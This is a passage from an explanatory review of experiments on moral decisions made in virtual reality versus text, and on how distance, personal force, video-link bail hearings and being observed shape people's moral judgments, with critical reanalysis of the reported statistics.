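Another group read the footbridge story on a computer, mixed in with nine other dilemmas. They pressed a key to answer "Is it morally acceptable to…?" and then "Would you do it?", with ten seconds for each question.

In the first study, with 20 students in each group, 70% of the VR group pushed the man. Among those who read the story, 20% called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it. In the second study, with 30 members of the public in each group, 63% of the VR group pushed him, while 10% of the readers called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it. In both studies, the share who pushed the animated man was more than 50 points higher than the share of readers who said they would. The mouse experiment shifted the average by only 18 points,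 even though it put live animals in front of people. The gap in the VR studies can't come only from comparing a judgment with a choice, because the readers also said what they would do.

Heart rates rose by about five beats a minute during the virtual dilemma in both studies. Among people who read the dilemma instead, they barely moved in the first study and rose by about 1.5 beats in the second. The virtual reality group's heart rates fell during the practice task, so wearing a headset doesn't explain the rise. But Francis and colleagues took the last reading after the crash, and watching someone die may have raised heart rates more than deciding did. The size of the rise did not predict who pushed.

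Francis and colleagues checked several other explanations. People who played more video games were no more likely to push. Another 40 participants answered written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard, and the device made no difference. The shouting from the track did not seem to be the cause either, since only one of the 14 students who pushed did so after it began.

Two problems remain. The written story told people that the stranger would die and the five workmen would live, whereas the voice in the headset mentioned only saving people and told anyone who was going to push to do it now. In the second study, the VR group also scored more than a standard deviation higher on a measure of selfish, callous traits, a gap that random allocation should almost never produce. This difference may be harmless, since the scores did not predict who pushed in that study.

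### The same people in both versions

Researchers can avoid unequal groups by giving everyone both the text and virtual versions. Patil and colleagues (2014) did this with 40 people and several versions of the switch dilemma, showing the virtual scenes on an ordinary monitor instead of a headset. On average, 76% of answers were utilitarian in text and 95% in the virtual scenes, according to Pucci and Gagliardi's 2025 review of 29 papers, *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*.

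The gap was larger among people who read the dilemmas first. Some of them called the sacrifice wrong when reading about it and then made it in the virtual scene. People who started with the virtual scenes tended to give the same answers afterwards in text. They may not have wanted to condemn what they had just done, or they may have kept the scene in mind and judged the written story as if they could see it. If they kept the scene in mind, their written answers would be better informed than ordinary ones, because the scene would have supplied something the text usually lacks.

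Niforatos, Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Would you do it?*, made the two tasks more alike. Thirty people answered "Do you pull the lever?" on paper and also pulled a virtual lever with a hand gesture. In the headset, they stood on a station platform and watched five people walk along a track into a narrow canyon and one person walk along a track on a cliff ledge. Neither track left room to escape the train. The person on the ledge was a child, a woman, a man, a soldier or an injured man, and each participant faced all five cases. Participants chose to pull the lever 76.7% of the time on paper and 82% of the time in VR.

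The published figures also show how well answers on paper predicted answers in VR. Thirty people and five cases make 150 pairs of decisions, with 115 pulls on paper and 123 in VR. The reported test statistic, 5.333, is the squared difference between the numbers of changes in each direction, divided by the total number of changes. The difference is 8, so there must have been 12 changes (64 / 12 = 5.333), ten from refusing to pulling and two the other way. The other 138 pairs matched, which gives 92% agreement and a phi coefficient of about 0.77, much higher than anything in the experiments with real stakes.

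Some of that agreement comes from the cases, because participants were much less willing to sacrifice the child in both versions. People may also have remembered their first answer and repeated it. The test of the mean shift treats the 150 pairs as if they came from 150 people. One participant who switched to pulling in all five cases would account for half of the ten changes in that direction, so the five-point rise could come from two or three people.

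Niforatos and colleagues found no effect of order, but they tested only whether people who began with VR pulled the lever more often overall. Patil and colleagues had found that order changed the size of the gap between the versions, which could happen without much change in the total.

Another 30 people faced a captured bomber who refused to reveal where his bombs were. They could leave, imprison him, kill him or choose among several kinds of torture. They chose physical torture alone 2.1% of the time on paper and 7.5% in VR, and a mixture of methods 0.8% of the time on paper and 8.8% in VR. In VR, some used a mixture of methods on the bomber's innocent wife, which nobody did on paper. When the bomber escaped and planned another attack, far more people used physical methods in VR, which Niforatos and colleagues interpret as a wish for retribution. They also admit that participants may have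 tried several methods "out of pure curiosity". A virtual room with a table of instruments gives people more to be curious about than a written list of options does.

### Different reasons

If VR only made people more willing to act, they might still give the same reasons for what they did. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, Terbeck, Charlesford and colleagues (2021) interviewed 107 people straight after they faced the footbridge dilemma, 60 in VR and 47 on paper. About 43% of the VR group pushed, and 30% of the paper group called pushing acceptable, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

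Their reasons did differ. The VR group talked more often about the man and the people on the track, while the group that read the story on paper more often cited abstract principles or consequences for themselves, such as breaking the law. Some of the VR group, but nobody in the paper group, said they had acted by mistake or on impulse. The VR group also reported more anxiety, tension and confusion, while the paper group reported sadness, guilt or no emotion.

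Terbeck and colleagues see this as support for the idea that judgment and action come from separate processes, but their design makes it hard to tell. Participants had signed up for either a VR session or a questionnaire study, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The questionnaire group also explained why they judged an act acceptable or unacceptable, whereas the VR group explained something they had done. People naturally mention principles when they explain a judgment, even if the same process produces both judgment and action.

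The interviews are more useful as evidence of endorsement. Of the 26 people who pushed the virtual man, seven said afterwards that they had made the wrong decision, compared with one of the 34 who did nothing. So 19 of the 60 people in VR (32%) pushed and did not call it a mistake, almost the same as the 30% who approved of pushing on paper. The comparison is rough, because some people who read the dilemma also doubted their answers, but it suggests that people reject some of the extra pushing in VR within minutes of doing it.

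### What makes people push

Francis and colleagues suggested an explanation based on psychologist Fiery Cushman's theory that people attach value to both actions and outcomes. Pushing someone feels bad in itself, and five deaths are a bad outcome. The deaths weigh more heavily against the badness of the push in VR, because a person there can see the five people, while a reader has to imagine their deaths.

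Maćkiewicz and colleagues (2023) tested this in two ways, as Pucci and Gagliardi recount. If vivid victims are the cause, making the harm of doing nothing easier to see and hear should increase pushing, but it made no significant difference. If people refuse because pushing feels bad, more should make the sacrifice when a gesture replaces the push. In VR, 53% made the sacrifice by pushing and 55% by a gesture, and in a second experiment the figure was 64% for both. An earlier experiment by Francis's group (2017) also suggests that vivid victims are not the cause. Participants used a robotic device to simulate the physical act but could not see the victims, and 54% still made the sacrifice, compared with 41% who approved of it in text.

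Strong emotion does not explain the results either. Pucci and Gagliardi report that Navarrete and colleagues (2012) found fewer utilitarian choices among people with higher arousal, while Patil and colleagues found more. Alcohol had no detectable effect on participants' choices in another experiment by Francis's group (2019). In the placebo group, 75% pushed in VR and 25% approved of pushing in the text version.

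| Experiment | Dilemma | Utilitarian in text | Utilitarian in VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | Switch | 76% | 95% |
| Niforatos and colleagues | Switch | 77% | 82% |
| Francis and colleagues, students | Footbridge | 20% | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, public | Footbridge | 10% | 63% |
| Francis's group, robotic device | Footbridge | 41% | 54% |
| Francis's group, placebo drinkers | Footbridge | 25% | 75% |
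| Terbeck and colleagues | Footbridge | 30% | 43% |
| Maćkiewicz and colleagues, pushing | Footbridge | 18% | 53% |

All eight differences go in the same direction, which is hard to attribute to chance, but they range from 5 to 53 points. Part of this variation comes from the text column, where approval of the same footbridge sacrifice ranges from 10% to 41%. The measured effect of VR therefore depends a good deal on which written version a researcher chooses for comparison.

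It also isn't clear that immersion itself changes people's choices. Pan and Slater (2011) gave people the same animated dilemma, in which a gunman attacks visitors to an art gallery, either on a desktop screen or projected around them in a room. Among those who had to act to save the larger group, 89% did so in the room and 67% at the desktop. The study had only 36 participants, so this gap amounts to a few people and is weak evidence for an effect of immersion. Sütfeld and colleagues (2019) ran a larger comparison, with 85 people in one experiment and 93 in another, in which participants chose whom to hit in a traffic accident. They varied both the headset and how realistic the scene was. Neither made much difference, and people spared the young over the old with or without the headset.

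In the traffic accidents, a driver hits someone whatever she does and only chooses whom, while on the footbridge the participant can choose not to push anyone. VR may have little influence on which people someone would rather save and much more on whether they are willing to do the harm themselves. The table offers some support for this, since the gaps are mostly larger for the footbridge than for the switch, but approval of the switch is already so high that it has less room to rise.

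A more recent experiment is evidence against the idea that a headset overwhelms people and leaves them unable to think. Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people switch and footbridge dilemmas while varying how much other mental work they had to do. Pucci and Gagliardi report that 36% of answers were utilitarian in VR and 18% in text, but that heavier mental work lowered the share from 33% to 20%. If VR acted mainly as a distraction, it should have lowered the share too.

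People in VR may simply be more inclined to act. Navarrete and colleagues have the best evidence against this, at least for the switch dilemma. In one condition, participants had to pull a lever to save the five. In the other, the five would be saved unless participants pulled it. About 90% chose to save the five in the first condition and 88% in the second, so most people left the lever alone when that saved the larger group. None of the footbridge experiments above required participants to refrain from acting to save the larger group.

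### Is pushing a virtual man a moral act?

Terbeck and colleagues describe what people do in VR as "actual moral behaviour". Navarrete and colleagues more cautiously call VR an "important intermediate step" and say acts in the outside world have legal, physical and emotional consequences that virtual ones lack. Francis and colleagues use the term "moral action" but say they do not aim to predict what people would do in real life.

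An obvious objection is that participants know nobody will be hurt. A raised heart rate shows that they found the scene gripping, but it doesn't show that they believed in it. People can react strongly to characters they know are artificial, as they did in a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Experience with video games didn't predict who pushed the man, but gamers and non-gamers alike may have treated the scene partly as a game. When Terbeck and colleagues asked the VR group whether they would make the same decision in real life, only half said yes, slightly fewer than in the paper group.

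Critics also find the scenes implausible. The philosopher Erick Ramirez (2019), whose arguments Pucci and Gagliardi summarise, says that participants don't know why they are in the scene. In the version that Patil and colleagues used, participants hung in the air above the tracks. In the footbridge scene that Francis and colleagues used, a voice outside the story suggested pushing the man, when the idea should have come from the participant. But making the scenes more realistic would create an ethical problem. Ramirez and LaBarge (2018) argue that if it would be wrong to put someone through an experience in reality, it is wrong to put them through a virtual one that they treat as real. Making a person feel that she has killed a man would be such an experience. If they are right, researchers can ethically run the footbridge dilemma in VR only because it feels much less real than the actual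 event would.

The gap between VR and reality would matter less if virtual choices predicted real ones. In *Development of an ecological, immersive approach to socio-moral reasoning assessment*, Neveu (2026) distinguishes two properties that defenders of VR often treat as one. Verisimilitude is how closely a task resembles everyday situations. Veridicality is how well people's scores on it match other evidence of how they behave. Higher heart rates and a feeling of "being there" bear only on verisimilitude. Neveu tested both properties in a VR task about everyday social conflicts. Among 62 adolescents, those who showed better moral reasoning in the task also tended to score higher on a questionnaire about prosocial behaviour. This evidence is modest and concerns reasoning about ordinary conflicts rather than killing, but it is the right kind. An equivalent study of the footbridge dilemma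 would test whether people who push the virtual man are also more likely to redirect a real shock later.

Virtual choices do resemble real ones in one respect. People treat the footbridge and the switch very differently in text, but less so in VR, and in the experiments with real shocks and real meals, having to act up close made no significant difference to what people did. The gap doesn't disappear in VR, however. Kissel and colleagues (2023) gave 33 people with headsets at home one of the two dilemmas. Everyone in the switch group pulled the switch, but only 60% of the footbridge group pushed the man.

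People acting in VR can also make errors that have nothing to do with morality. Samuel and colleagues (2020) gave drivers in a simulator two seconds to avoid five pedestrians. When the alternative was to hit one pedestrian, 43% steered away from the five. When the other side was empty, only 62.5% did, even though there was no moral reason to hit the five. The rest had not looked in time or could not react, and a researcher who recorded only which way they went would have counted them as refusing the utilitarian option.

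The written answer is not necessarily correct, because a virtual scene gives people information that a paragraph leaves out, such as how close the train is or how it would feel to stand behind the man. If that information leads someone to see a good reason for pushing, her change of mind deserves the same respect as any other, but not if she pushed because a voice told her to hurry. Domurat, a psychologist at the University of Silesia, argues that VR is worth using when a person's viewpoint, emotions or social surroundings are part of the decision being studied, but not just because it is vivid. By that standard, a headset adds little to a question about which victim to save, but may be necessary for finding out whether someone could bring herself to push.

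Niforatos and colleagues hope to use the choices people make in VR as training data for ethical AI, but they also recommend detecting the desire for retribution in those choices and removing it. This requires a standard other than the choices themselves for deciding how people ought to act.

### Why distance cannot explain both effects

Barque-Duran and colleagues think that people give more utilitarian answers on a phone because it makes the victims seem more remote. VR is supposed to make the victims seem closer, but it also produces more utilitarian answers. The share accepting the footbridge sacrifice is between 43% and 75% in VR, the closest medium, 22% on the computer, and 34% on the phone, the most distant. Greater distance can't always move answers in the same direction, because the computer is in the middle and has the lowest share.

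Distance could still explain both results if phones make the man on the bridge less vivid while VR makes the five people on the track more vivid, since either change might favour pushing. But Maćkiewicz and colleagues made the harm to the five more vivid without increasing the number of participants who pushed. Alternatively, distance may explain the phone result but not the VR result, since people in VR heard an urgent voice, held a joystick and saw what happened next.

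The switch and footbridge dilemmas cover only one of the four situations in the CNI model, so a rise in acceptance doesn't show which of the model's three parameters changed. The parameter that changes may also differ between a phone and a headset. Researchers could find out by changing what the sacrifice achieves. If people in VR still pushed the man to his death when it would only save the five from a few bruises, concern for the consequences could not explain their choice.

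## Distance from the person affected

The phone and headset results are hard to reconcile partly because "distance" has several meanings. Someone making a decision may be many metres from the victim, be unable to see or hear him, harm him through a machine instead of with her own muscles, or think of him abstractly, as one of the people on the track. A judge on a video link can be miles from a defendant and still see his face, while someone who presses a button to open a trapdoor under the man beside her is close to him but uses little force. Moving a moral question onto a screen changes some of these things but not others, so it matters which of them affect people's answers.

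### Using one's own muscles

People who object to pushing the man off the footbridge could be reacting to how near he is, to the touching or to the pushing. Greene, Cushman and colleagues tested these separately in *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009). They gave people in public places in New York and Boston one of four versions of the story, in which a bystander called Joe could push the man with his hands, push him with a pole, drop him through a trapdoor using a switch right beside him, or drop him using a switch farther away. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how acceptable the action would be.

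Moving the agent, Joe, and his switch away from the victim made no detectable difference (p = 0.74), and neither did having him push with a pole instead of his hands (p = 0.23). But people found pushing with the pole less acceptable than pressing the nearby switch (p = 0.006). The difference was 0.4 standard deviations, so a random reader of the switch version would rate the action as more acceptable than a random reader of the pole version would about 61% of the time. Greene and colleagues call the feature that mattered *personal force*, which means that the agent's own muscles produce the force that hits the victim. Shooting someone doesn't count, because an explosion drives the bullet.

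A second story gave the same result. Someone in a speedboat can rescue five drowning swimmers only by getting rid of a passenger who cannot swim. On a seven-point scale, people rated pushing him out by hand 2.28 and pushing him with an oar 2.33, but they rated accelerating so that he fell off the back 3.30.

Personal force seems to affect people's judgments only when the agent uses it deliberately. In another version, Joe has to run along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will save the five. If he knocks a man off by running into him, people find this about as acceptable as diverting a trolley. They find it less acceptable if he pushes the man out of the way, though Joe's body supplies the force and the man dies in both cases.

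*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated much of this online with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries, by 0.27 to 0.59 standard deviations. Again, touching the victim made no difference. The dependence on intention was clear in Western countries but uncertain in Eastern ones. Strict exclusion rules removed 81% of participants from the main analysis, but the effect of personal force remained when the researchers included everyone.

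The replication did not repeat the comparison between the near and far switches. The original finding that physical distance doesn't matter therefore rests on a comparison of groups of 160 and 82 people, which could easily have missed an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. The finding does agree with the experiment with human shocks, where proximity had no significant effect on choices.

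To study why personal force puts people off, Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, used *process dissociation*, a simpler relative of the CNI model. This method compares responses to pairs of dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver can avoid hitting a mother and child only by swerving into an old woman. In the other, she can avoid them only by swerving into a group of children, which would be a worse outcome. Concern for outcomes (U) is the share of people who refuse to swerve in the second case minus the share who refuse in the first. Aversion to causing harm (D) is the share who refuse in the first case divided by 1 − U. If 40% refused to hit the old woman and 90% refused to hit the children, U would be 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and D would be 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

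In the experiments, more personal forms of harm raised D and lowered U, which a simple count of sacrifices didn't reveal. If the result is right, a hands-on act adds a feeling of disgust and also leads people to give less weight to what the act would achieve. But process dissociation doesn't measure a general reluctance to act separately, as the CNI model does with I, so that reluctance raises D even if people feel no more strongly about harm. Ludwig and colleagues also define "personal" more broadly than Greene and colleagues do, and count driving into someone as personal even though the engine supplies the force.

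It is much less clear that personal force changes what people do, since neither the VR experiments that replaced the push with a gesture nor the experiment with children's meals found a clear difference in choices. Greene and colleagues asked only for opinions about Joe. So the difference between the switch and the footbridge may lie mainly in people's judgments rather than their actions. Researchers can measure that difference well on a screen, but not whether people find it physically hard to push someone, because every answer takes the same click.

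### Seeing and hearing the victim

The best-known evidence that a victim's closeness changes behaviour comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give a man called the "learner" a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The learner was working for Milgram and received no shocks. Milgram counted participants as obedient if they continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Across four versions of the experiment, each with 40 participants, he moved the learner progressively closer to the participant.

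| Position of the learner | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Next room, pounds on the wall but does not speak | 65% |
| Next room, voice audible | 62.5% |
| Same room as the participant | 40% |
| Same room, participant must force his hand onto a shock plate | 30% |

In Milgram's experiments, adding the learner's voice to his pounding on the wall made almost no difference to obedience. The large drop came when the learner was in the same room, where he could also see who was hurting him. Having to hold his hand down lowered obedience by another ten percentage points, but that is a difference of only four people and could easily be due to chance. Because this was the step that added bodily force, the results are weak evidence that force matters once the victim is close.

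*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 conditions of Milgram's experiments, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% continued to the end. Eight factors predicted obedience, including the participant's distance from the learner and from the experimenter. When the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end. Both the learner and the experimenter put pressure on participants, and moving either one away weakened his influence.

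A second reanalysis, the meta-analysis *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, covered eight of the experiments. It found that participants were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be let out. More people stopped at that point in the experiments with less obedience, but disobedience did not increase as his expressions of pain grew louder. If participants stopped because he had withdrawn his consent, they were responding to information he could also have given them in writing.

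Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, came close to testing this. Their learner was a computer-generated woman, and all 34 participants knew it. Twenty-three saw and heard her throughout, while 11 met her briefly and then received her answers as text. Six of the 23 stopped before the last shock, and none of the 11 did. The difference could be due to chance. If the same six people would have stopped in either group, all six would have landed in the larger group about 7.5% of the time.

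The participants' hesitation is more convincing evidence. When the woman stopped answering near the end, people who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before marking her silence as a mistake, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of them read the question out again, which nobody in the text group did. Twelve of the 23 people who could see her said they had wanted to stop at some point, compared with one of the 11 in the text group.

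The woman protested and asked participants to stop only in the version with sight and sound, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing and hearing her from the effect of knowing that she objected. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how written protests would have affected participants.

Even so, no one was suffering, and neither group had any reason to think that a shock would hurt someone. The reluctance of people who saw her grimace shows that a face and a voice can influence people without giving them any information about actual harm.

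### Bail hearings by television

Courts provide a rare comparison between decisions made by screen and in person when the consequences are serious. A judge who sets bail decides how much money an arrested person must pledge to go free before trial, and people who cannot raise it stay in jail. On June 1, 1999, Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, began holding most felony bail hearings by closed-circuit television. The defendant stood in the courthouse basement, and the judge saw him on a monitor upstairs.

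*Efficiency and Cost* (Diamond, Bowman and colleagues, 2010) analysed 645,117 bail decisions from 1991 to 2007. It calculated the average bail for each month, corrected for inflation, and tested whether bail jumped in June 1999 relative to the earlier trend. Bail had been falling by about 0.66% a month. At that rate, it would nearly halve over the eight years before the change, so comparing average bail before and after June 1999 would hide much of a sudden rise.

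Average bail rose by $20,958, or 51%, when the television hearings began. It rose by between 54% and 90% for each of the six offences the researchers examined separately. In homicide and serious sexual assault cases, which were still heard in person, average bail rose by 13%, which was not statistically significant.

As with the correlations in the mouse experiment, we need a direct comparison to tell whether the two groups differed, and the published standard errors allow a rough one. The two rises differ by 38 percentage points, with a standard error of about 13, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the in-person cases are an imperfect control, because they made up less than 3% of the total and their average bail was more than ten times as high.

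The bigger difficulty is that the 51% may include some of the effect of centralising bail hearings, as well as the effect of television. In late 1998, a few months before the cameras arrived, the county moved the hearings from police courts around the city into one central court. The statistical model allows for only one break, in June 1999, so it may not separate the two effects. The central court heard 100 to 150 cases a day, for about 30 seconds each.

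The black-and-white television picture also flickered, and its contrast was so poor that judges had particular trouble seeing defendants with dark skin. A defendant had to look at a monitor instead of the camera to see the judge, which could make him appear to be avoiding eye contact. His public defender was upstairs and had never met him. She read out a few facts that an investigator had collected at the holding pen, and he couldn't lean over and tell her that his criminal record contained a mistake.

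Losing contact with a lawyer could have raised bail even if the judges reacted the same way to a defendant on a monitor as to one in the room. Diamond and colleagues describe an experiment by Douglas Colbert and others in which every defendant appeared by video at a bail review, but only some, chosen at random, had a lawyer in the courtroom. Those with lawyers were more likely to have their bail reduced or to be released without paying.

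Hatton (2020), in *Impact of Remote Bail Proceedings on Bail Decisions*, a review for the University of North Carolina, points out that the Cook County analysis did not account for defendants' criminal records or previous missed court dates. A change in the kind of people arrested could therefore explain some of the rise, but only if the change was sudden and mostly did not affect the charges still heard in person. Hatton adds that the study covers only felonies and the amount of bail, not misdemeanours or other conditions of release. Hatton found no other relevant American study.

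Locke Bowman, who co-wrote the study, had also sued the county over the hearings. In The Appeal's *Video Hearings*, he recalls that video made the defendant "seem like not a real person". The county went back to live hearings in December 2008, days after the lawyers received the preliminary results. The study's data end a year earlier, so they can't show whether bail fell again, which would have been a valuable second test.

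Diamond and colleagues cite a study of asylum hearings in 2004 and 2005 in which people who appeared in person were nearly twice as likely to win as those who appeared by video. Nobody knows how the immigration courts chose who would appear by video, so the cases may have differed from the start. In *Remote Adjudication in Immigration* (2015), the law professor Ingrid Eagly found that detained people with video hearings were more likely to be deported, but that judges did not reject their claims more often. Instead, fewer of them hired a lawyer or applied to stay. If something similar happened in Cook County, the screen may have changed the defendants' behaviour as much as the judges'.

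None of this shows which bail decisions were right. Nobody asked the Cook County judges whether they stood by the higher amounts, and the researchers did not examine whether defendants turned up for trial. The study also deals in averages, so it can't show how well a judge's decision on a screen predicts what she would decide about the same person in person.

### Thinking of people in the abstract

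Barque-Duran and colleagues' explanation of their phone results resembles *construal-level theory*, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to this theory, people think about remote events in terms of general features and purposes, and about near ones in concrete detail. An event can be remote because it is far away in time or space, or because it happens to a stranger. Applied to morality, the theory predicts that people judge remote acts by principle and near ones by their particular circumstances.

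This doesn't tell us which answer people will give, because "save as many as you can" and "do not kill" are both principles. Barque-Duran and colleagues used abstraction to explain why people focused on the five lives, whereas FeldmanHall and colleagues thought that a lack of detail leads people to favour the rule against hurting others. Each explanation fits its own experiment, but a theory that can explain both results doesn't help much in predicting the result of a new experiment.

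Experiments have also given mixed results. Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) reported that people judged bad acts more harshly, and good acts more favourably, when the acts seemed distant. Gong and Medin (2012) found the opposite. Žeželj and Jokić (2014) ran four large replications to resolve the disagreement. Social distance had the effect reported in 2008, but placing an act in the near or distant future had no consistent effect. Directly prompting people to think abstractly, the supposed mechanism behind the effect of distance, produced the reverse of the 2008 result.

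*Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* applies the theory to another contrast, between making a decision and advising someone else. Questionnaires often mix the two. Greene and colleagues asked whether Joe's act was acceptable, whereas Ludwig and colleagues asked participants what they would do themselves. A researcher who compares answers to these two questions may unintentionally be comparing social distances.

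### Missing facts and missing pressure

If a person gives one answer from a distance and another in person, one way to find out why is to tell her, while she is still at a distance, everything she would have learned by being there. If she then gives the same answer she gives in person, she had been missing a fact. If her answer doesn't change, being there probably puts some kind of pressure on her, although a few facts, such as how frightened somebody is, are hard to put into words.

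In Milgram's experiments, participants who couldn't hear the learner demand to be let out lacked a relevant fact. Someone who judges a defendant without knowing about an error in their criminal record also lacks a relevant fact. Even philosophers who argue that distance is morally irrelevant in itself can agree that someone judging from a distance may know less.

It is harder to say what someone learns from a face. Diamond and colleagues cite studies in which mock jurors rated child witnesses as more honest and more intelligent when they testified in person than when they appeared on television. Those ratings don't show that jurors were better at telling who was lying in person. A judge who sees a defendant up close may also respond to his looks, or to how dangerous he seems. Diamond and colleagues accept that video could help some defendants by making them look less threatening.

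Pressure doesn't always distort judgment, either. A judge may find it uncomfortable to send a man to jail while he stands in front of her, but on reflection she may be glad of the discomfort because it makes her take the decision seriously. In Philadelphia, where defendants also appear by video, judges sometimes cut the feed when a defendant starts asking questions, according to bail fund volunteers who spoke to The Appeal. That spares the judge an awkward moment, but it may also keep her from hearing something she needed to know. In Milgram's laboratory, participants felt pressure from the learner to stop and from the experimenter to continue to 450 volts. Someone who wanted them to act on their own best judgment would have had good reason to remove the experimenter from the room and keep the learner there.

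A court could test the two explanations by randomly assigning defendants to appear in person or by video, and giving those on video a clear picture and a lawyer at their side. If defendants on video still received higher bail, missing facts would be a much less likely explanation.

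## Anonymity and being watched

Milgram's participants were much less obedient when the experimenter was out of the room. People who answer moral questions on a screen usually have nobody watching them, which may affect what they say.

Privacy can mean several things. A person is *unidentifiable* if nobody can connect her answer to her, *unobserved* if nobody sees her give it, and *alone* if nobody else is in the room. A voter at a polling station has people around her, but none of them can tell which ballot is hers. Someone paid to rate moral dilemmas at home is alone and unobserved, but the company paying her knows her account number and may check her work later. A student who fills in an anonymous survey in a crowded lecture hall is unidentifiable to the researchers, but the person behind her can read her screen. Experiments on "being watched" often change more than one of these conditions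 at once.

### Why refusing might look better

The usual reason for expecting observers to matter is that people trust someone more if she refuses to sacrifice one person for several. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, showed people two strangers' answers to the footbridge dilemma. One approved of pushing the man because it is better to save five lives than one, and the other disapproved because killing is wrong even if it has good consequences. In one experiment, 219 people then imagined playing a trust game with each stranger, in which they could send the stranger any part of 30 cents. The experimenter would multiply whatever they sent, and the stranger could return some or keep it all. Participants sent 63% of the money to the stranger who disapproved and 40% to the one who approved, and 80% said they would rather play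 with the one who disapproved.

*People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* reports that people who refuse to drop a man through a trapdoor seem more trustworthy in a trust game than people who would drop him, but are not actually more trustworthy. If observers judge people this way, anyone who wants to be trusted has a reason to refuse when they can see her answer, whether or not she deserves the trust.

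FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt by other researchers to reproduce the basic finding, and it succeeded. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, however, the advantage in sacrificial dilemmas was only 0.24 standard deviations. It came from a dilemma about a vaccine and not from the footbridge dilemma, perhaps because online participants had seen the footbridge dilemma too many times.

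The advantage also depends on who is watching. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023), 930 people played a series of trust games and mostly trusted partners who shared their view on whether to accept the sacrifice. In a pilot study, participants preferred partners who wouldn't push the man off the footbridge, but they also preferred partners who would flood a small town to save a larger one.

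This complicates the theory's prediction. If observers trust people who agree with them, the most popular answer earns the most trust. Most people refuse to push the man but would pull the switch, so being observed should make a person less willing to sacrifice someone in the first case and more willing in the second.

In *Impression Formation and Impression Management*, Rom (2017) tested whether people adapt their answers to an audience. She asked 200 Americans to imagine an interview for a scholarship they badly wanted. Half read that the foundation wanted someone good-natured and helpful, and half read that it wanted someone skilled and ambitious. The last interview question was a dilemma about a vaccine. Participants rated how appropriate it was to cause the harm in the dilemma on a scale from 1 to 7, once as they would answer privately and once as they would answer in front of the interviewers.

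| Foundation looking for | Private answer | Answer to the interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Good-natured, helpful people | 5.28 | 4.37 |
| Skilled, ambitious people | 5.16 | 5.40 |

The public answers moved towards what each audience seemed to want, while the private ones hardly differed, so an audience can push people in either direction. However, participants gave both answers one after the other, which encourages them to make the two different. The interview was also imaginary, and the "private" answers weren't really private, because participants had to tell them to the researcher.

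### Dilemmas in front of an observer

In *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas*, Lee, Sul and Kim (2018) used real people as observers. Forty-eight Korean students first answered 20 dilemmas alone in a cubicle. The experimenters then told half of them that, because of a technical fault, two people would follow their answers on a linked monitor and write them down, and showed each student the pair sitting at the monitor. The other students saw the same two people without a monitor and heard that the computer would encrypt their answers and keep them anonymous. Everyone then went back to the cubicle and answered 50 more dilemmas, though nobody actually watched either group.

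All 48 students were therefore alone at a screen, but only some believed that two people could see their answers and knew whose they were. The experiment tests the combined effect of being observed and being identifiable, and doesn't test the effect of having other people in the room.

In "personal" dilemmas, which involve direct bodily harm, the students who thought they had observers refused the sacrifice 64% of the time, compared with 52% in the anonymous group. They were also less confident and took longer to answer, about 3.2 seconds instead of 2.6. Afterwards they were quicker to recognise words for warm personality traits. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the students had been trying to seem warm.

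The difference in refusals is 0.70 standard deviations, which is large. But with 24 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.3, so the true effect could be tiny.

FORRT's *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas* records a larger 2026 replication by Szumowska and colleagues that did not find the same pattern. Observation did not affect some types of dilemma significantly more than others (F = 0.237, p = 0.768). An F value below 1 means that the pattern was weaker than chance variation alone would typically produce. The statistics imply a sample of about 156 people, more than three times the original. The interaction between observation and dilemma type accounted for 0.2% of the relevant variation in answers, compared with 9.4% in Lee's experiment.

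Strictly speaking, observers could still have made people refuse more often in every type of dilemma. But one type was non-moral, with questions such as whether to replace the walnuts in a brownie recipe with macadamia nuts. If observers raised refusals equally for those questions, concern about seeming kind would be a strange explanation for the increase.

The replication was part of SCORE, a programme that repeated research from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that about half of the papers replicated and that the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. If the effect of observers shrank in the same proportion, it would be a little under 0.3 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, researchers would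 need about 200 people in each group, more than even the replication had.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An Asymmetric Effect*, studied company rather than scrutiny and found that people refused more often when a confederate, someone secretly working with the experimenters, was merely present. In a second experiment, people who imagined a pleasant interaction with the confederate also refused more often, but people who imagined only the person did not. This fits poorly with the idea that people refuse in order to protect their reputation, because an imaginary companion can't see their answers. Perhaps thinking about a friendly encounter makes hurting people seem worse.

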